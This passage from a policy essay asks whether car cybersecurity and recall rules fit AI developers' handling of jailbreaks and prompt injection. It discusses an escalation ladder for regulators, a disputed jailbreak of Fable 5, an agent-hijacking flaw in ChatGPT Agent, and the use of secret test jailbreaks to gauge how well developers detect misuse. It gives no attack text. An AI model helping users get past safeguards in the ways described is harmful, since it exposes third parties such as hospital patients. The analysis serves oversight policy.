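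| Restricted use | A serious jailbreak still works despite temporary protection | A weaker model handles the affected subject, or only verified customers keep access | 14 days, renewable once after independent tests |
| Emergency suspension | The jailbreak gives serious help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, and restricting use would not contain it | The developer takes the model offline | 72 hours, or up to 30 days if independent tests confirm the danger; then only a court can extend it |
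| Ban on new releases | The developer repeatedly misses ordered deadlines or hides evidence | The developer can't release another frontier model until it passes an audit | Review every 90 days |

The authority could go straight to a suspension if the evidence justified it, but it would have to give the developer its reasons in writing. If some of the evidence were secret, a judge could examine it in private. Fines could accompany any of the compulsory measures. A developer that challenged an order in court would still have to notify its business customers of the dispute, much as a carmaker sends owners a provisional notice. The developer's notice would leave out how to exploit the vulnerability.

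Under this ladder, Amazon's report would have led to a request for information on the night of 11 June. Testers would have tried the same tasks on other models over the following days. If they had confirmed Anthropic's results, the reported behaviour alone would not have justified even a compulsory fix, and Fable 5 would have stayed online. If the technique had also worked on tasks that only Fable 5 could do, the authority could have ordered a fix or restricted the model's use for computer security. Good evidence that a hostile group was already using it for serious attacks could have justified taking the model offline for 72 hours.

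Three days is very little time for testing, but Rasser argues that an emergency review only has to check one specific claim, and that the testers would already know the model from examining it before release. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, but Rasser puts its staff at roughly 30 people and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. CAISI could probably manage one emergency review at a time, but several developers might need reviews at the same time if a jailbreak transferred between their models.

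Restricted use also depends on a classifier that recognises questions about computer security and sends them to a weaker model, and the jailbreak may work by disguising those questions. If it does, the authority would have to limit who can use the model instead. Anthropic could not do this in June because it didn't know enough about its users. Developers that want to avoid a total shutdown should therefore build a way to verify trusted customers in advance, so that a hospital's security team, for example, can keep working while unverified users are locked out.

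## Where the comparison between cars and AI models fails

A car stays much the same for years, and most buyers want its flaws fixed. Often neither is true of an AI model and its users. AI models also differ from cars in what counts as a flaw, how easily an attacker can switch to a rival's product, and how much of the harm anyone can measure. Each difference weakens the case for applying at least one of the carmakers' duties to AI developers, though most of the duties can still apply with changes.

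### When the customer is the attacker

The owner of a hackable car is the likely victim of an attack, so they have good reason to read a recall notice. The person who jailbreaks an AI model is usually its user. If the jailbreak helps that user break into a hospital's network, the patients who suffer may never have used the model.

Two duties in car regulation need changing for AI models, because a model's user may also be the attacker. Carmakers must tell owners about defects and updates, and their monitoring must respect drivers' privacy, particularly with regard to consent. But notifying a jailbreaker warns the wrong person, and monitoring achieves little if an attacker can opt out of it. The AI developer should warn people who can guard against the harm, such as hospital security teams. It should also tell all users that it checks conversations for dangerous use, and limit who can read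 those conversations, because almost none of the users are attacking anyone.

In some attacks on AI systems, the user is the victim. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two flaws that the US government's testers at CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could control a session remotely and impersonate the user. The testers' attack worked about half the time. This kind of attack resembles the Jeep hack much more than a jailbreak does, and carmakers' duties to notify and repair could apply to it almost unchanged.

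Cars have hostile owners too. Some disable the pollution controls, which exposes people nearby to more pollution. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, describes this tampering as a well-known problem and calls for penalties that deter it. It also calls for the "highest possible security protection" for pollution controls and for the odometer, which a dishonest seller might wind back.

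VicOne's *How the Euro 7 Emissions Regulation Redefines Compliance for the Automotive Industry* says the detailed Euro 7 rules adapt UN Regulation No. 155 to address owners who tamper with their cars' emissions controls. VicOne, which sells car security products, counted almost 200 online discussions a day in 2024 about manipulating exhaust treatment systems. Some owners rewrite the engine unit's software, while others attach a device that imitates messages on the car's internal network. The security consultancy NCC Group also thinks the anti-tampering rules rely on the management systems that carmakers already need for cybersecurity. Regulators have therefore extended a system designed mainly against outside attackers to cover owners, which suggests that it could cover a model's users too.

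Tampering with a vehicle is easier to police than jailbreaking a model. An altered exhaust pollutes for years, and an inspector can find it at any time, whereas a jailbreaker can get a dangerous answer in a minute, which a later inspection can't undo. Removing a van's speed limiter is a closer parallel, because the driver could kill a pedestrian before anyone inspects the van. Even then, the driver endangers people with only one van at a time, and the police can stop it.

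Under Euro 7, manufacturers should also not deny independent businesses the tools and information strictly necessary to develop and install replacement parts. Professional security testers similarly need access to Fable 5, but Anthropic expects to block much of their routine work, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), until it can better restrict access to "known good actors". An AI rule that required strong safeguards could also require a way for verified defenders to get past them.

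Unlocking paid features is a much weaker parallel. Some carmakers have fitted heated seats and then charged owners to switch them on. An owner who gets around the charge costs the maker money but endangers nobody. The AI equivalent might be a trick that evades a usage limit or reveals the hidden instructions a developer gives its model. Anthropic does not try to prevent people from extracting such instructions and publishes them itself. A duty to respond to every bypass would require developers to handle these tricks alongside jailbreaks that get a model to help with weapons, so the duty should depend on whether a bypass could harm other people.

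### A line that the developer drew

No carmaker intends strangers to unlock its customers' cars, so a maker can hardly deny that something is wrong once a researcher shows it is possible. A jailbreak, however, bypasses a policy that the developer set and can change, so a request that needs a jailbreak in June may be allowed in August. Anthropic says it may add items to its list of prohibited cyber uses or remove them. Fortune (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoping that they could be tuned.

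People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and said the model was "liberated". Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said Pliny had gotten around the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

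Anthropic may well be right that those answers could do little harm. But most people use "jailbreak" to mean getting a model past its refusals, and a company that reserves the word for serious cases can truthfully report very few jailbreaks. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude from rewards, on similar grounds, potentially harmful uses of an AI product that are already possible with other tools.

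The duty to mitigate vulnerabilities within a reasonable time is weaker for AI models, because a developer could close an awkward report by changing its policy to allow the reported behavior. The duty should therefore also require staff to judge each report by the policy in force when it arrived, and the developer to record every later policy change with its reasons. Some changes will be justified, for instance when free tools can already do what the developer was blocking.

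Under US law, carmakers don't decide what counts as an unreasonable risk, which is what triggers a recall. An AI law could similarly treat serious help with mass-casualty weapons as a defect, whatever the developer's own policy allowed. Such a test does not guarantee action, however. NHTSA declined to order a recall of Hyundais and Kias that lacked immobilisers but worked as designed.

### Security analogies and flaws without a final fix

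Some security specialists object to comparing AI flaws even with ordinary software flaws. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that comparing the two kinds of injection was dangerous. The NCSC does not give his full surname.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database its instructions and the user's text separately, so that the database never executes the text as an instruction. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that designers should limit what the system can do when an injection succeeds. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he suggests not using a language model for the task.

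His argument is about text planted by outsiders, but it also applies to jailbreaks, because the user's words and the developer's instructions both reach the model as text. Resilient Cyber cites a more general result from June 2026, when Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Anthropic concedes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

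Others still find the security comparison useful. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) likens the search for jailbreaks to the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the maker doesn't yet know about. It expects attackers to keep winning until developers find more principled defences. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) accepts that securing AI systems will never be complete, and recommends repeatedly breaking and fixing them to make them as hard to break as possible.

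Vassilev's proof rules out certifying a model as impossible to jailbreak, but developers can still make jailbreaks rarer, slower and more expensive. UN Regulation No. 155 requires proportionate protection and continual monitoring, which a developer can provide without a permanent fix. The duty to respond therefore still makes sense for AI models, though for many jailbreaks it will continue indefinitely.

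### Products that change within weeks

Under UN Regulation No. 155, vehicles belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces that affect cybersecurity, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. A maker can therefore fix many small flaws without creating a new type. A name and an underlying architecture would describe an AI product poorly, because a new classifier can change what the product will do for users without changing either.

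Requiring an authority to approve every version of an AI model would delay the most important fixes. Italy allows up to 11 days to audit a carmaker's management system. If an AI authority took that long over each version, a developer that changed its safeguards monthly would spend 132 working days a year waiting, more than half the year's working days. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day, and an 11-day review would have left its users exposed for far longer.

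Approving only the company's processes avoids this delay. An auditor could check that staff test each new classifier and record the results, without having to approve each release. Illinois has mandated safety audits for frontier AI, as the disclosure newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July. But a company with excellent procedures can still release a weak AI model. For the same reason, carmakers also need approval for each vehicle type.

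The release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a government's permission can guarantee little. In late June 2026, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of government-vetted partners. It opened the model to the public on 9 July, after the White House approved a wider release. According to *Policy Pulse*, Britain's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks within hours. The case doesn't prove that testing each version is useless, because permission to widen access is not the same as a thorough safety approval. But it does suggest that an authority would need skilled attackers to make such an approval worth the delay.

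AI developers should therefore need approval for major changes but not for routine ones. A company certificate could cover new classifiers if the developer tested them. The developer could need a separate test before release when it trains a new underlying model, gives an existing one powerful new tools, or removes a layer of safeguards. Developers would argue about what counts as major, just as carmakers can argue about what is essential to a vehicle type. But a rule that let developers strengthen safeguards without review, and required a review before they removed one, would at least not delay urgent fixes.

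One advantage of the car rules is that they require carmakers to assess how a vehicle's parts interact with each other and with outside systems. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) criticise AI testers for concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the systems and people around them. An old model that a business has just connected to its payment system may need fresh approval more urgently than a new model.

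### Attackers who switch to another model

Repairing a car's brakes protects the people around that car whatever other carmakers do, but blocking a jailbreak may only send the user to another model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest model available. FAR.AI estimates that the strongest models would cost over a hundred times as much to jailbreak as the weakest. The money one developer spends on safeguards may therefore protect the public much less than it protects that developer's reputation.

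The contrast with cars is less clear for theft. A thief who can't start one Kia can try the next, so a patched car may stay safe partly because the thief steals a neighbour's car instead. But finding another vulnerable car on the street is harder for a thief than opening another AI model's website is for a jailbreaker.

Switching to a model with weaker safeguards may also mean using a less capable one. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, according to an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026). CAISI based this on 285 security challenges.

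A slow fix for a car still protects every journey the car makes afterwards, but a slow fix for an AI model may hardly matter if attackers can by then get the same ability from another model. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in September. If the closed model's developer fixes a jailbreak by the start of April, the fix denies attackers that ability for five months. If the developer takes until the start of August, the fix denies it for only one month. From September, determined attackers can download the open-weight model, and no developer can deliver a fix to copies already on their computers.

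AI developers should still have a duty to fix disclosed vulnerabilities, with a shorter deadline than carmakers have, but the duty needs a common minimum across developers. FAR.AI has published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a frontier model should withstand. It relies only on defences that some developers already use, so others can't easily argue that it is impractical. Governments could require the models they buy to meet it. This requirement wouldn't apply to developers that sell nothing to governments or release their weights freely, but it would leave attackers with fewer poorly protected models to switch to.

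### Harm that nobody counts

Misuse of an AI model can be harder to count than car thefts or crashes. Insurers could count thefts of Hyundais and Kias, and crashes leave wreckage and police reports. When a jailbreak helps someone plan an attack, the only record may be a conversation on the developer's servers, or on the attacker's own computer if the model has open weights. Prevented misuse is even harder to count, because a blocked user may have been a student or novelist rather than a criminal.

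Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, so the danger is real, but this doesn't show how common it is. After Pliny's posts, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Outsiders can't repeat that review, and it could have missed skilled attackers, who would have tried to look like ordinary customers.

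Even with perfect records, regulators would learn little about whether safeguards against the worst harms work. Suppose a model had a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and a 0.1% chance with them. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the safeguards had worked, even though they had cut the annual risk by nine-tenths.

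The duty to confirm every year that protections are still effective works less well for AI models than for cars. A carmaker can support its report with records of thefts, crashes and attacks on its vehicles. If an AI developer knows of no incidents, the reason may be excellent safeguards, poor monitoring or luck. The duty can still work if developers base their reports on tests instead of incidents.

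Outside testers could also measure how well the developer's monitoring detects misuse. If they secretly ran 200 successful jailbreaks on ordinary accounts and the developer noticed 120, its detection rate would be 60%. If the same monitoring had found 30 real cases that quarter, the true number would be about 50. Real attackers may hide better than testers, so 50 could be too low, but it would be more useful than the 30 alone. Testers would need protection from having their accounts closed, and the developer would need to keep its monitoring staff from learning which accounts belonged to testers.

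### Whether another set of rules fits better

Given these differences, perhaps AI developers should start from rules other than those for cars. The strongest case is for ordinary software disclosure, because researchers and developers already understand it, it needs no approval of each product, and it suits companies that can change their software in a day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave base their proposed clearinghouse on CERT/CC. The NCSC and Britain's AI Security Institute said bounty programmes for safeguard bypasses could help in the way that vulnerability disclosure helps ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

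Software disclosure has two important gaps. First, the organisation behind CVE numbers defines a vulnerability by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, and a jailbreak that produces a nerve-agent recipe may leave all three intact. Second, disclosure is largely voluntary. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

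The EU Cyber Resilience Act fills the second gap by making good disclosure practice a legal duty. Makers of covered products must have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, neither of which UN Regulation No. 155 requires. They must also report exploited flaws within short deadlines. Most can assess their own products, so the Act could suit the small AI companies in that survey better than car-style approval would. But like CVE numbers, the Act mainly deals with product security, so it would need a broader definition of vulnerability to cover most jailbreaks.

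Medical-device rules handle frequent changes best. In the United States, a maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a plan that describes future changes to a device and how the maker will test them. If the agency agrees, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan could cover most classifier updates. Device regulators also weigh a product's benefits against its risks, which would help with over-blocking. These rules would be difficult to apply to frontier models because a device has a stated medical purpose, while people use a frontier model for almost anything.

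Defenders of the car comparison can reply that it adds duties that last as long as the product is in use, and protection from physical harm for people who never chose the product. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a support period can end while people still use the product. Medical device rules mainly protect patients, who stand to benefit from the device. Pedestrians hit by a car resemble the victims of an attack planned with help from a jailbroken model, because neither group benefits from the product involved.

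Harm to strangers is the more convincing of these two points. Lifelong duties add little for a hosted model, because its developer can retire it, and a developer could hardly meet them for open-weight copies that people have downloaded. But protecting strangers justifies limits that a customer would never request, such as safeguards that the customer can't switch off.

For routine vulnerability reports, a mandatory version of the disclosure process used for software would suit AI better than the car rules do. Anyone who found a jailbreak would have somewhere to report it, and the company could release a fix without waiting for official approval. The car rules are more useful when a company keeps ignoring reports, because the regulator can then refuse to approve its next product.
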